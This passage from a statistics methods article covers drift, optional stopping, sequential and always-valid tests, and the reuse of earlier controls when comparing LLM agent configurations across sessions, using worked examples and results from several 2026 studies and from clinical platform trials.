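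| The treatment ran later than its control | Drift between the arms | The group pools the new control runs with the old ones |
| The first result was unclear | Missing a real effect | Each further test is another chance of a false positive |

### Replacing failed runs

*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of what written skills add to an agent, treats API time-outs, network faults, refused software licences and crashed runners as infrastructure failures. Its rule is to repeat or flag such runs and never count them as failures by the model.

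This rule is harder to apply when comparing two arms, because the treatment may cause some of the faults. For example, a notebook that adds model calls gives each run more chances to hit an API time-out. If the group replaces every run that times out, the notebook arm's success rate describes only runs without time-outs. Reporting the number of replacements in each arm would at least show the imbalance.

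Replacements can also introduce a session effect into an interleaved experiment. Suppose that on Thursday technical faults end 10 of 50 treatment runs and 2 of 50 control runs. The group replaces them on Friday, when every team's success rate is 20 points higher. The replacements raise the expected rate by 4 points in the treatment arm and by 0.8 in the control arm, so a notebook with no effect appears to raise the success rate by 3.2 points. Repeating the whole batch that contained each failed run avoids this, because runs from both arms then move to Friday together.

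When their servers were overloaded, Hou and colleagues stopped all batches of one question set and reran them in full on the same version of the code, with fewer tasks in parallel. They analyzed only the new batches and fixed the analysis rules before computing the affected results. This timing matters because restarting after seeing the scores amounts to a second attempt at the experiment. A group that discards every experiment without a significant result and tries once more has a false-positive rate of almost 10%.

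Choosing which results count after seeing them can bias a comparison much more. Nguyen simulated a strict rule for accepting a modified agent, with and without the experimenter dropping the worst tasks afterwards. With every task kept, a useless modification passed in less than 2% of simulations. With the worst tasks dropped, it passed in 32% on a set of 72 tasks and in 41% on a set of 200. Replacing only the disappointing runs would cause the same kind of bias.

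*LLM-IDEA* (2026) compares a team of five agents with a single agent. Its rule for valid runs, set before data collection, counted a run only if it ended by reaching a cap on model calls. With the cap at 130 calls, four single-agent runs were excluded because they hit a cost limit after 109 to 125 calls. Even a rule set in advance can remove more runs from one arm than from the other, so it helps that *LLM-IDEA* also reports the scores of the four excluded runs.

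### A fresh control for a late treatment

Suppose a group has a stored control arm in which 12 of 40 runs succeeded. In a later session, the treatment succeeds in 22 of 40 runs. To check for drift, the group also makes 40 new control runs alongside the treatment runs, and 18 of them succeed. The group can now make four comparisons:

| Comparison | Success rates | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
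| Treatment against old control | 55% and 30% | 25 points | 0.02 |
| Treatment against new control | 55% and 45% | 10 points | 0.37 |
| New control against old control | 45% and 30% | 15 points | 0.17 |
| Treatment against both controls pooled | 55% and 37.5% | 17.5 points | 0.07 |

The p-values are normal approximations, and exact tests would give somewhat higher ones.

Only the comparison with the new control is concurrent. In that comparison, the estimated treatment effect is 10 points, with a 95% interval from −12 to 32. The interval includes zero, so the result that looked convincing against the old control is now inconclusive. The interval also includes the original estimate of 25 points, so the new comparison doesn't show that the treatment is useless.

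The lack of a significant difference between the old and new controls does little to justify pooling them, even though 80 control runs would give a more precise estimate than 40. A test with 40 runs per session would detect a rise in the true success rate from 30% to 45% only about 28% of the time. The 95% interval for the drift runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 36.

Pooling equal numbers of old and new control runs leaves half of the drift in the comparison, so the pooled effect is 7.5 points larger than the concurrent one. A non-significant drift test therefore does not justify pooling.

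Pooling the old and new controls only when the drift test finds nothing doesn't help much either. If the success rate rises from 30% to 45% and the treatment does nothing, this policy leads to a false effect being reported in about 11% of experiments, compared with about 5% when only the new control is used. Some statistical models use old controls while estimating the drift, but they require their own assumptions.

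The group should also decide which comparison is primary before starting the new runs. Otherwise it has four p-values to choose from, and the lowest comes from the most biased comparison.

### Adding runs to only one arm

The new control was useful because it ran alongside the treatment. If the treatment arm had finished on Thursday, control runs made on Friday would also have been non-concurrent, but later than the treatment instead of earlier. The second control in *The Envelope Layer* had this problem because it ran on a different day from the labelled runs.

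Adding runs only to the treatment arm has the same effect, because the enlarged experiment is no longer concurrent. Suppose the group runs each arm 50 times on Thursday, then adds 50 treatment runs on Friday, when every team scores 20 points higher. The treatment arm's average rises by 10 points even if the notebook does nothing.

The group should therefore add runs in whole interleaved batches that contain both arms. It then calculates the difference within each batch, as before, so Friday's better conditions cancel out. This means repeating some treatment runs even if the group only wanted a more precise control.

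*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes an experiment in which answers were added only to the baseline. The experiment tested whether a debate among five copies of a small model beats a simple vote over independent answers from the same model when both use the same number of tokens. The plan called for 16 independent answers to each of 250 multiple-choice questions. But the debate used 19,571 tokens per question, as many as about 22 answers, so the planned baseline used fewer tokens than the debate.

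Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later collected eight more answers per question, using the original prompt, temperature, seeding method and question list. With these added, the debate's deficit relative to the vote grew from 1.5 to 2.6 points. *PACE* keeps the planned 16 answers as the primary result and labels the extension exploratory. The intervals for both versions include zero, so the choice did not affect the conclusion.

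This top-up was low-risk because the reason for it was unrelated to statistical significance and the model ran locally, so no provider could have updated it. Other conditions on the computer could still have changed between the debate and the extra answers. Without the label, a reader could not have known that part of the baseline was added later.

A difference between old and new controls need not come from drift, as a second late baseline in *PACE* shows. In this task, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence about four candidates. The planned vote over five answers was right on 7.7% of items and the debate on 18.2%. A later vote over 30 answers, which used about as much compute as the debate, was right on 1.0%.

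The larger vote probably did worse because each agent's share of the evidence favoured the same wrong candidate, so adding votes made a wrong majority more likely. The debate's lead grew from about 10 points to 17, but the debate was still right less often than random guessing (25%).

### Adding runs because the first result was unclear

An experiment with 50 runs per arm has only about an even chance of detecting a true 20-point effect, so collecting more data after an unclear result is reasonable. The risk comes from testing the data more than once.

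Suppose 20 of 50 control runs and 28 of 50 treatment runs succeed in an interleaved experiment, giving a p-value of 0.11. The researchers add 50 runs per arm, also interleaved, which brings the totals to 42 successes in 100 control runs and 56 in 100 treatment runs. The p-value falls to 0.048, and the researchers report an effect.

The calculation behind the p-value of 0.048 assumes that the group would have tested only once, after 100 runs per arm. But the group would also have claimed an effect after 50 runs if the first p-value had been below 0.05, so a notebook with no effect had two chances to appear to have one.

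The two tests overlap, because the second includes all the data of the first. Let $Z_1$ be the difference between the arms after the first stage, divided by its standard error, and $Z'$ the same quantity for the new runs alone. For stages of equal size, the value for all runs together is very nearly

$$Z_2 = \frac{Z_1 + Z'}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the notebook has no effect, $Z_1$ lies outside ±1.96 in 5% of experiments. In another 3.3%, $Z_1$ lies inside these limits but $Z_2$ lies outside, so the false-positive rate is about 8%. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal stages raises the rate to about 14%, and testing after each of ten raises it to about 19%.

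Adding runs only after promising results reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the group adds a second stage of runs only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, the false-positive rate is still about 7%.

Checking after every result is much worse. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations of game-playing agents, each up to 5,000 hands long, with a true effect of zero. An experimenter who stopped as soon as an ordinary confidence interval excluded zero would have claimed an effect in 61% of the evaluations. Half of those claims came within the first 59 hands.

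### Limits for repeated tests

The simplest remedy is to fix the final number of runs in advance and test once. Researchers can still watch for crashes during the experiment, as long as they don't compare the arms. If the group in the example had planned 100 runs per arm from the start, its p-value of 0.048 would have been valid. But with a fixed number of runs, researchers cannot stop early when the effect is large or continue when the result is unclear.

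Group-sequential designs allow a planned number of tests and make each one stricter. In a 1977 paper on clinical trials, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same p-value threshold at every stage. With two equal stages, that threshold must be about 0.029 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, so the group's p-value of 0.048 would not pass.

A two-stage Pocock design needs about 11% more runs at its full size than a single test with the same chance of detecting an effect, but the group can stop halfway if the effect is already clear. The group has to adopt the limit before the first test. If it runs the first test at the 5% level, that test alone has a 5% false-positive rate, so a second test raises the overall rate above 5%, however strict its limit.

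Always-valid tests, which most papers call anytime-valid, need no schedule. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines them as tests whose false-positive rate stays within its limit no matter when the experimenter stops. One way to build such a test is to treat the experiment as a series of bets.

The group starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and stakes 30% of its current capital on the treatment before each batch, which consists of one control run and one treatment run. If only the treatment run succeeds, the capital grows by 30%. If only the control run succeeds, it shrinks by 30%. Otherwise it stays the same. If the notebook has no effect, gains and losses are equally likely, so the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the group may claim a benefit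 as soon as the capital reaches 20. If the true success rates are 40% for control and 60% for treatment, this takes a little over 80 batches on average.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the experimenter stops because the budget ran out or the run "looked done". But the guarantee requires suitable units for the bets, such as fair pairs or independent episodes. In an experiment on teams, each bet should use the result of a whole team's run.

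An always-valid test protects against repeated looks but not against drift. Bets within a batch remain fair when the session changes, because both runs share the new conditions. But suppose the group bets on new treatment runs paired with stored control runs. The stored control succeeded 40% of the time, and on Thursday every team succeeds 60% of the time, with or without the notebook. The capital would grow as it does with a real 20-point effect, and the group would falsely report a benefit after about the same 80 pairs.

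Some of these methods also have only approximate guarantees. *AV-AIVAT* monitored its simulated evaluations with two kinds of confidence sequence, which are intervals designed for repeated checking. One produced no false positives. The other, which relies on a large-sample approximation, had a false positive rate of 10.4%, though it also detected the smaller of two simulated effects in 81% of evaluations.

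Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. At each step, their method calculates the probability that this test will reject at the end if the remaining data are generated with no effect. The experimenter stops when this probability is high enough. If the final test has a level of 2.5%, the probability reaches one half at any point in at most 5% of experiments where there is no effect.

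Repeated checks take some computing time, but according to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the savings in evaluation time and samples often outweigh it. With teams of agents, where one run can take hundreds of model calls, the time spent on checks hardly matters.

### An untouched sample

A group that has looked at its data can treat the first result as a reason for a new experiment and analyse the new runs alone. In the example, the second stage had 22 successes in the control arm and 28 in the treatment arm, out of 50 each, which gives a p-value of 0.23. The new runs do not confirm the effect, but a test with 50 runs per arm would detect a true 14-point effect less than a third of the time. A confirmatory sample therefore usually has to be larger than the first one.

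Nguyen faced this decision with the third modified agent, whose 4.1-point gain narrowly missed the required p-value. Nguyen had estimated beforehand that the test would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time, which was an obvious argument for adding runs. Nguyen instead recorded the agent as not confirmed and concluded that a further test needs tasks that no experiment has used.

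New runs on the same tasks would not have been enough, because Nguyen had built this agent after seeing how an earlier agent did on them. Nguyen had validated 579 tasks, but 479 had already appeared in some experiment, which left only 100 unused.

### Bayesian stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation when the credible interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width, or when more data barely narrows it. A 97% credible interval has a 97% probability of containing the true score, given the data and a prior, which describes how plausible each score was before the data were collected.

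Pilditch tested the program in nine settings with about 200 test items, repeated ten times each. Every evaluation ran to the end, and the program recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.006 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale. Stopping for precision is also less prone to false positives than stopping for significance, because an interval's width depends little on which arm is ahead.

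The method assumes that the results are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same results is equally probable. Pilditch warns that model drift during an evaluation can violate this assumption. If a team succeeds in 30% of runs on Monday and 50% on Thursday, early and late results are not interchangeable. A program that stops on Monday would report a narrow interval around 30%, and Monday's data could not show that the rate differs on other days.

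Pilditch recommends shuffling the test items so that the easy ones do not all come first. Shuffling does not correct for drift, because runs made on the same day share that day's conditions whatever order the items are in.

The program also stops each combination of model and task separately. If a group ran two arms this way, the control might stop on Monday while the treatment continued until Thursday, so the stopping rule would make the comparison non-concurrent. The group can avoid this by applying the rule to the difference between the arms and stopping both after a complete batch.

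Bayesian statisticians justify such flexible stopping with the Stopping Rule Principle. Suppose 20 of 50 runs succeeded, including the last. The group may have planned to do 50 runs or to stop at the 20th success. Under either plan, the probability of the data is proportional to $\theta^{20}(1-\theta)^{30}$, where $\theta$ is the true success rate. With the same prior, the Bayesian conclusion is therefore the same under both plans, whereas a p-value can depend on the plan.

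The objection is about how often a procedure produces false claims. A group could check its data after each of five stages and claim an effect whenever a 95% credible interval excludes zero. With a nearly flat prior, that interval is almost the same as an ordinary confidence interval, so the group would make a false claim in about 14% of experiments on treatments with no effect, just as it would with repeated p-values.

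A Bayesian can reply that an effect of exactly zero is practically impossible under a flat prior, so the group chose the wrong prior for a treatment that may do nothing. If true effects occur as often as the prior implies, the stated probabilities are correct on average under any stopping rule. The disagreement is largely about whether to trust the prior. Nobody knows how often additions such as the notebook help a team of agents, so it makes sense to check error rates as well.

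The two approaches can also agree. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If the no-effect hypothesis specifies all the probabilities, the Bayes factor behaves like the capital in the betting test. It then reaches 20 in at most 5% of experiments without an effect, however often the group checks the data.

Simulations can test whether a particular Bayesian method's intervals contain the true value as often as claimed. In one simulation by Pilditch, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited sample sizes rather than to a flaw in the statistical model, and stresses that the program guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it contains the true value.

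## Reusing an earlier control with a statistical correction

A group with hundreds of stored control runs may want to include them in its analysis. Clinical statisticians face the same choice whenever a drug joins a platform trial late. Some compare the drug only with concurrent controls, while others also use the earlier control patients and a model that estimates how much outcomes have drifted.

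The argument for using only concurrent controls is that randomization, like interleaving, exposes both groups to the same drift, but the earlier patients had no chance of getting the drug. Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, generalizes this into a rule that a control group should contain only patients who could have been assigned to the treatment. The permutation test described earlier supports the same rule. Earlier controls could only have been controls, so their labels never change in the shuffle, and Bofill Roig and colleagues note that they add no power to such a test.

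The case for keeping the earlier patients is that every additional control patient adds to the burden of a trial. Bofill Roig and colleagues describe a possible trial for a liver disease in which each participant needs two biopsies. A smaller control group would spare some people the biopsies, but without the earlier controls it would also make the trial more likely to miss a drug that works. These controls are much better than ordinary historical data because they enrolled under the same protocol and often at the same sites. With small samples, the gain in precision from including them can outweigh a small bias. Viele prefers modelling time to treating the earlier patients as historical data. He adds that the model mainly requires the difference between arms to stay constant, which researchers already assume in most trials when they report a single treatment effect. But he would almost never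 reduce the number of concurrent controls.

### What regulators recommend

In its revised draft of *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (June 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration advises that platform trials "should generally only use concurrent control subjects" for primary comparisons. The reasoning, as PharmTech (2026) summarises it, is that earlier controls may improve precision, but changes in standard care can introduce bias. Viele's interpretation is that the draft does not rule out earlier controls for sponsors who can justify using them and who discuss it with the agency early.

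The draft is not binding, and the Federal Register (2026) lists 24 August as the deadline for comments. For trials that use only concurrent controls, the FDA also recommends accounting for any changes in the share of participants assigned to a drug, for example by comparing within each period when the share was constant. The same remedy applies to the uneven 80/20 split in the section on interleaved batches.

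EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, planned to cover non-concurrent controls in a reflection paper on platform trials and first aimed for a draft in March 2024. Slides by Roes on a work plan for 2025 to 2028 still list the paper as ongoing.

### The step-function model

The usual correction divides the experiment into periods and gives each its own level. With two periods, the model is

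$$Y = \mu + \tau_k + \nu P + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the control's expected result in period 1, and $\tau_k$ is the effect of arm $k$, which is zero for the control. $P$ is 0 in period 1 and 1 in period 2, so $\nu$ is the shift in every arm's results between the periods.

In an experiment with two arms, this model gains nothing from the old control runs. Suppose the control ran in both periods and the treatment only in period 2. The data then contain three averages, $\bar C_1$ and $\bar C_2$ for the control and $\bar T_2$ for the treatment, and the model has three unknowns, which it can fit exactly:

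$$\bar C_1 = \hat\mu, \qquad \bar C_2 = \hat\mu + \hat\nu, \qquad \bar T_2 = \hat\mu + \hat\tau + \hat\nu$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

$$\hat\tau = \bar T_2 - \bar C_2$$

The old average $\bar C_1$ helps to estimate the drift, but it has dropped out of the treatment estimate, which is just the concurrent comparison. In the fresh-control example from the last section, the model would therefore give the same 10-point effect as the comparison with the new control. With continuous outcomes, the old runs also help to estimate the run noise, but Bofill Roig and colleagues find that this matters only in very small samples.

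If period 2 has no control runs either, as in the power-grid group's original comparison, the model can't separate the drift from the treatment effect.

### A third arm in both periods

Old controls become useful when another arm runs in both periods. Suppose the power-grid group had also been testing teams with a fixed leader. On Monday it ran the control and the leader arm in interleaved batches, and on Thursday it ran both again, together with the notebook arm.

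The group now has two ways to estimate how well the control does on Thursday. It can use Thursday's control average directly, or it can take Monday's control average and add the change that it saw in the leader arm:

$$\bar C_1 + (\bar A_2 - \bar A_1)$$

Let every arm have the same number of runs on each day it ran, and let one unit be the variance of one such average. The direct estimate has a variance of 1 unit. The indirect one has a variance of 3, because it combines three averages. The best mixture weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so it gives the direct estimate three quarters of the weight and the indirect one a quarter. Its variance is

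$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2 \cdot 3 = \tfrac34$$

The notebook average adds 1 unit of variance, so the variance of the estimated notebook effect falls from 2 units to 1.75, or by 12.5%. With 50 runs per average and success rates near 50%, the standard error falls from 10 percentage points to about 9.4.

That is a modest improvement from 150 other runs (50 old control runs and 100 runs of the leader arm). It may still be worthwhile if the group needed all those runs anyway. But if the group repeated the leader arm on Thursday only to make the correction possible, using those 50 runs for the control would have been better, because it would have reduced the variance to 1.5 units.

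Unlimited Monday runs in both arms would also reduce the variance only to 1.5 units, because the 50 leader runs on Thursday would still be noisy. Adding linking arms helps more, and with ten variants that all ran on both days, the variance would be about 1.55 units.

The calculation assumes that drift moves the control and the leader arm by the same amount. If the control changes by $\delta_C$ and the leader arm by $\delta_A$, the estimated notebook effect is off by

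$$\tfrac14(\delta_C - \delta_A)$$

If a new model version raises the control by 12 points and the leader arm by only 4, the corrected estimate overstates the notebook's effect by 2 points, and adding runs doesn't reduce this error. The correction also requires Monday's two arms to have run in the same sessions. If the leader arm ran on Tuesday instead, the correction would include any overnight change.

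### What the simulations found

In 2022, Bofill Roig and colleagues simulated a trial that starts with a control and one drug and adds a second drug halfway through. The control and the first drug each had 125 patients before the addition and 125 after it, and the second drug had 250. They ran 100,000 simulated trials for each scenario and tested only for a benefit, with the false-positive rate set at 2.5%.

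When drift was the same in all arms, the step-function model kept the false-positive rate at its intended level, even when outcomes rose gradually or rose and then fell. It also detected real effects more often than a comparison with concurrent controls alone. Without drift, the sample sizes imply power of about 63% with concurrent controls alone, 71% with the model and 80% with simple pooling.

This changed when the control and the first drug's patients drifted by different amounts. When the control improved by 0.1 standard deviations and the first drug's patients improved less, the false-positive rate rose, in some cases above 5%. When the first drug's patients improved more than the control, the rate fell below 1%, but the test missed more real effects. If the first drug's patients did not change at all, the rate works out at about 4.4%, compared with about 8% for simple pooling, so an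 imperfect correction can still be better than none.

The errors were larger for success-or-failure outcomes. In one set of scenarios, the control's success rate rose from 70% to 75%, and the first drug, which was harmful, had a success rate of 48% in period 1. The false-positive rate for the second drug exceeded 10% when the first drug's results lagged far enough behind the control's.

Success rates raise another difficulty, because whether drift is equal across arms depends on the scale. In logistic regression, the usual model for success rates, equal drift multiplies every arm's odds (successes divided by failures) by the same factor. Drift that raises one arm from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5, and the same factor would raise an arm at 90% to only about 93%. If drift instead adds the same number of percentage points to every arm, or multiplies every success rate by the same factor,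 the logistic model is wrong and its false-positive rate can differ from the intended one.

*Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) simulates larger trials in which four or ten drugs join one after another, with 250 patients per drug and 10,000 simulated trials per scenario. It compares several ways of modelling time. The table combines its results with those of Bofill Roig and colleagues.

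| How the model treats time | When it keeps the false-positive rate | Power compared with concurrent controls alone |
|---|---|---|
| A separate level for each period | Equal drift of any shape | Higher if the drugs overlap in time |
| A smooth curve (spline) | Equal drift without sudden jumps | Higher even without overlap |
| Periods as random effects | No drift | Higher |
| Period levels, plus random differences in drift between arms | Equal drift; smaller errors than the first method if unequal | Higher if the drugs overlap in time |
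| Period levels, plus a separate drift for each linking arm | Unequal drift too, if treatment and control share theirs | Practically the same |

The random-effects model fails because it pulls its estimates of drift towards zero and so corrects for only part of the drift. In some scenarios its errors were largest under moderate drift, because it corrects more fully for strong drift. The last model in the table is safe because it lets every linking arm drift in its own way, but then those arms provide no information about the control's drift, and the old controls become useless again.

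Separate period levels are a better choice than a smooth curve for agent experiments. A smooth curve has some appeal for a group with no linking arm, because it raised power by about 3 percentage points in the ten-drug trials without any overlap. But it produced too many false positives when outcomes jumped suddenly, as they do when a provider replaces a model overnight.

Krotka and colleagues also tried the methods on data from a real trial of a drug for a rare brain disease. They used the severity scores from before treatment, so the true effect was zero, and they left out the early patients of one arm to imitate a late start. Patients who enrolled later had milder disease. Pooling all controls gave an estimated effect of −1.70 points on the severity scale, using concurrent controls alone gave −0.41, and the period model gave −0.01. The period model's estimate was so close to zero partly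 by luck, since its standard error was 1.90. The standard error with concurrent controls alone was 2.03, so the model reduced the variance by about 13%.

### Agents that drift by different amounts

Equal drift is a doubtful assumption for language-model agents, particularly if the arms differ in how many steps they take. Suppose the control is the 30-step team from the earlier example, and the linking arm is a single agent that needs 10 steps. When accuracy per step falls from 98% to 96%, the team's success rate drops by 25 points, but the single agent's would drop by 15. With equal numbers of runs, the correction makes the treatment look 2.5 points worse than it is. Switching to odds doesn't fix this, because the team's odds fall to 35% of their former value and the single agent's to 44%.

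A service change could also affect only agents with long histories, for instance if the provider starts to shorten long prompts. In the warning-label experiment on OpenClaw, the attack success rate rose between the first and second sessions by 28 points with the weak label and by 10 points without it. The second session was so small that this difference could be due to chance, but nothing in the data supports the assumption that drift was equal in the two conditions.

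It can also be hard to predict which arm a change will affect more. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, studied coding dialogues in which a user withdraws an earlier instruction. In one arm the model saw the dialogue as written, and in another it saw a list of the instructions still in force. One model, Kimi K2.7 Code, often used up its limit of 1,024 output tokens before answering. Depending on the number of instructions, this left 13% to 29% of answers empty with the dialogue and 51% to 94% with the list.

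When Zhu raised the limit to 4,096 tokens in a pilot, empty answers fell from 22.9% to 2.0% with the dialogue and from 90% to 20% with the list. The drop was 21 points in the dialogue arm and 70 in the list arm, which had the apparently simpler prompt. Zhu made this change deliberately, but a provider could cause a similar effect by changing a limit on reasoning or output.

The power-grid group could test whether its control and leader arm drifted equally by comparing their changes from Monday to Thursday. With 50 runs per arm per day, however, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two changes only if that difference were at least about 40 points. Bofill Roig and colleagues warn that such checks also have little power in clinical trials. They recommend that anyone who uses earlier controls in the main analysis also report the result with concurrent controls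 alone.

The correction is easiest to defend when the linking arms closely resemble the control, for example the same team with a slightly different prompt, and when many of them have run in the same sessions. A group with one old control arm and one new idea would gain more from new control runs than from the correction.

### A placebo arm added later

Zhu's study also contains a late arm with a measured drift check. In this experiment, a user asked Qwen3-8B for several extra helper functions in a program and then cancelled one of them. The model still wrote the cancelled function in 13.5% of usable answers. When the prompt ended with a one-sentence reminder that the user had cancelled it, the rate was 8.7%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 8.5).

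To test whether any extra sentence would have had this effect, Zhu used a placebo, an irrelevant reminder about document-numbering rules. The original design had no placebo arm, so Zhu ran one separately and paired each answer with earlier ones from the same dialogue and repetition number. With the placebo, the model wrote the cancelled function in 14.0% of answers, 5.3 percentage points more often than with the real reminder (95% interval 1.8 to 9.0).

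Like Chen's matching, this pairing can't remove drift, so Zhu also measured the drift between the runs and reported a range from −2.26 to +2.26 points. At the unfavourable end of that range, the real reminder would still beat the placebo by about 3 points. But the lower limit of the original interval, 1.8 points, is smaller than the possible drift of 2.26 points, so a reader who compares only the two ranges could conclude that the check is inconclusive.

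Assuming the worst drift and the worst sampling error together would be too pessimistic, because they are unlikely to coincide. If the drift range is a 95% interval and the two errors are independent, the combined interval for the reminder's advantage over the placebo runs from about 1 to 9.5 points. Drift alone is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, though the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

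The calculation also assumes that the measured drift applies to prompts with an added note. If Zhu measured it on dialogues without one, the check could miss a change in how the model treats the last sentence of a prompt. The evidence on whether the placebo had any effect is even weaker. The interval for its difference from no note runs from −4.5 to 4.0 points before any allowance for drift, so Zhu does not claim that merely adding a note has no effect.

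The check was much better than assuming that nothing had changed, but a new batch with both notes in shuffled order would have made it unnecessary. That batch would have been cheap, since Zhu's calls to Qwen3-8B for the entire study cost $5.58.

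## Preregistered mechanisms

Interleaving and statistical correction both deal with comparing success rates. The power-grid group could also write down beforehand how it expects the notebook to raise the success rate, then look for the intermediate steps in the logs. If Thursday's gain came from a new model version instead, some of those steps might be missing.

Preregistration means fixing the hypotheses, design and analysis in a dated record before seeing any outcomes. Researchers might predict only the outcome, such as "teams with the notebook will find the fault more often". If they preregister a mechanism, they also predict how that outcome will come about. In this example, they could predict that agents will read the notebook and stop opening log files that another agent has already searched, so the team will cover more files before its time runs out and find the fault more often.

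### Predictions for the notebook

To test this path, the group needs more than two arms. In a placebo arm, each agent gets a private notebook that no other agent can read. This adds the same tool and about the same number of model calls, but no sharing. In a low-dose arm, only two of the eight agents can read the shared notebook, and in a medium-dose arm, only four can.

| Registered prediction | What the log must contain | Result that would refute it |
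|---|---|---|
| Agents read each other's entries | Every read and write, with its time | Agents write entries but hardly ever read them |
| They then repeat less work | Each time an agent opens a file that another agent has searched | Repeat openings do not fall, or they fall before anyone has read an entry |
| More readers means less repetition | Repeat openings with 0, 2, 4 and 8 readers | No downward trend |
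| A private notebook does not help | Repeat openings and successes in the placebo arm | The private notebook helps as much as the shared one |
| Teams find the fault more often | The scored outcome | The success rate does not rise |

A treatment can be useful even if its proposed mechanism is refuted. If private notebooks also raise the success rate from 40% to 64%, notebooks are worth having, but the group was wrong about why they help.

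The predictions also have to suit the sample size. Suppose the true success rates with 0, 2, 4 and 8 readers are 40%, 48%, 56% and 64%. With 50 runs per arm, the four observed rates would come out in that order less than half the time. A test for an upward trend would detect it in roughly seven out of ten experiments, so the group should register the trend rather than the exact order.

The first link is whether the treatment reached the agents, which is easy to overlook. In the experiment with four prompt discrepancies, Nguyen used a program to rebuild all 75,606 requests and confirm that every run's prompts contained the intended change and no other. Three of the discrepancies changed 85% to 90% of the requests, but the fourth changed only 21%. Without this check, the lack of a detectable effect could have meant that the changes never reached the model.

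### The argument against drift

The argument that such a pattern counts against drift has four premises:

1. If the notebook works in the registered way, the logs will probably show the whole pattern.
2. If the notebook does nothing and something else changed between Monday and Thursday, the whole pattern is unlikely.
3. The group fixed the pattern before the runs, so it could not pick whichever signs happened to fit.
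4. The logs show the whole pattern.

The results then favour the notebook over drift. How strongly they do so depends on a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{the notebook works as registered})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{drift alone})}$$

The second premise is plausible for some kinds of drift. A faster server lets more runs finish in time, but it gives agents no reason to avoid files that others have searched.

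However, a better model might both find more faults and repeat less work. Suppose a working notebook always raises the success rate and reduces repeat openings, while drift raises the success rate half the time. A higher success rate alone then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the notebook. If drift also reduced repeat openings half the time, independently of success, seeing both changes would give a ratio of 4. If instead nine in ten drifts that raise success also reduce repeat openings, the ratio is only 2.2. Real changes do move several measures together, as the Mistral update in Vasilyev's study did.

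A change of model may also have affected an intermediate indicator in *LLM-IDEA*, where a council of five agents infers the laws of an invented physics from the motion of two bodies. The agents must find an attractive force, then the exponent of a correction to it, then a hidden property of the bodies. One registered experiment gave some councils a curve-fitting tool and others data from several pairs of bodies. Councils with only the tool found the exponent on all 8 seeds and the hidden property on 1. Councils with only the extra data found the exponent on 2 seeds and the hidden property on all 8. All four registered predictions held.

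Drift that helps every arm equally can't produce this crossover, and both arms used the same models on each seed. But one of the models was retired halfway through, so the last four seeds ran on a different set of models. Councils with only the extra data found the exponent on none of the first four seeds and two of the last four. Four seeds are too few to prove that the models caused this, though *LLM-IDEA* considers the second set stronger at finding the exponent. If all the runs without the tool had come before the change and all those with it after, any improvement from the new models would have looked like an effect of the tool.

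The other half of the crossover adds little to the likelihood ratio because that prediction could hardly have failed. Data from a single pair of bodies cannot reveal the hidden property, and the prompt that came with the extra data stated that such a property existed.

### Vague predictions and precise ones

The third premise fails if the record is vague. "The notebook will improve coordination" could mean more messages, because agents discuss the entries, or fewer, because they no longer need to ask. If the group can choose among ten independent signs after the runs, it will find at least one that passes the 5% threshold by chance in 40% of experiments. The group therefore has to record each sign, its direction and the smallest change that counts.

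Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, made much more precise predictions. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received partial information about a hidden state and divided their bets among the possibilities. According to the theory, one agent's wealth should grow faster than another's by exactly the amount of extra information it has. Before the runs, Qian publicly committed to a maximum error of 0.05 nats (a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats of information). The largest error was 0.046 nats.

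Each additional signal normally adds less to what a group can earn, but Qian also predicted where this pattern would reverse. In a control case, two signals were worthless separately but revealed the answer together. Qian predicted that the pair would be worth at least 0.35 nats more than the sum of their separate values, and the difference was 0.62 nats.

Such narrow predictions are hard to satisfy by luck, but an agent that calculates probabilities correctly will satisfy both, so they mainly test that ability. Meeting a precise prediction is evidence against drift only if drift would have led to a different result.

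Qian's record also listed the conditions under which the data could not answer the question. A second experiment tested whether groups of 20 agents respond smoothly to rewards, which the theory predicts only if the agents stay spread out. Their spread fell below the registered minimum in all 72 runs, so the verdict was "cannot answer" rather than a refutation. The power-grid group needs a similar rule in case its agents never read the notebook.

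### Registering a non-concurrent design

Even if the group registers everything, including a plan to do all control runs on Monday and all notebook runs on Thursday, the difference between the arms still includes the session difference, because registering a schedule does not change the servers. Comparing Monday's repeat openings with Thursday's has the same problem.

Drift least distorts the comparisons made within Thursday, between shared and private notebooks and between different numbers of readers. If these arms share interleaved batches, the session effect cancels, but the private-notebook arm is then a concurrent control with an extra feature. If the group instead tested two, four and eight readers on successive days while the service steadily improved, drift alone could produce a perfect dose-response pattern.

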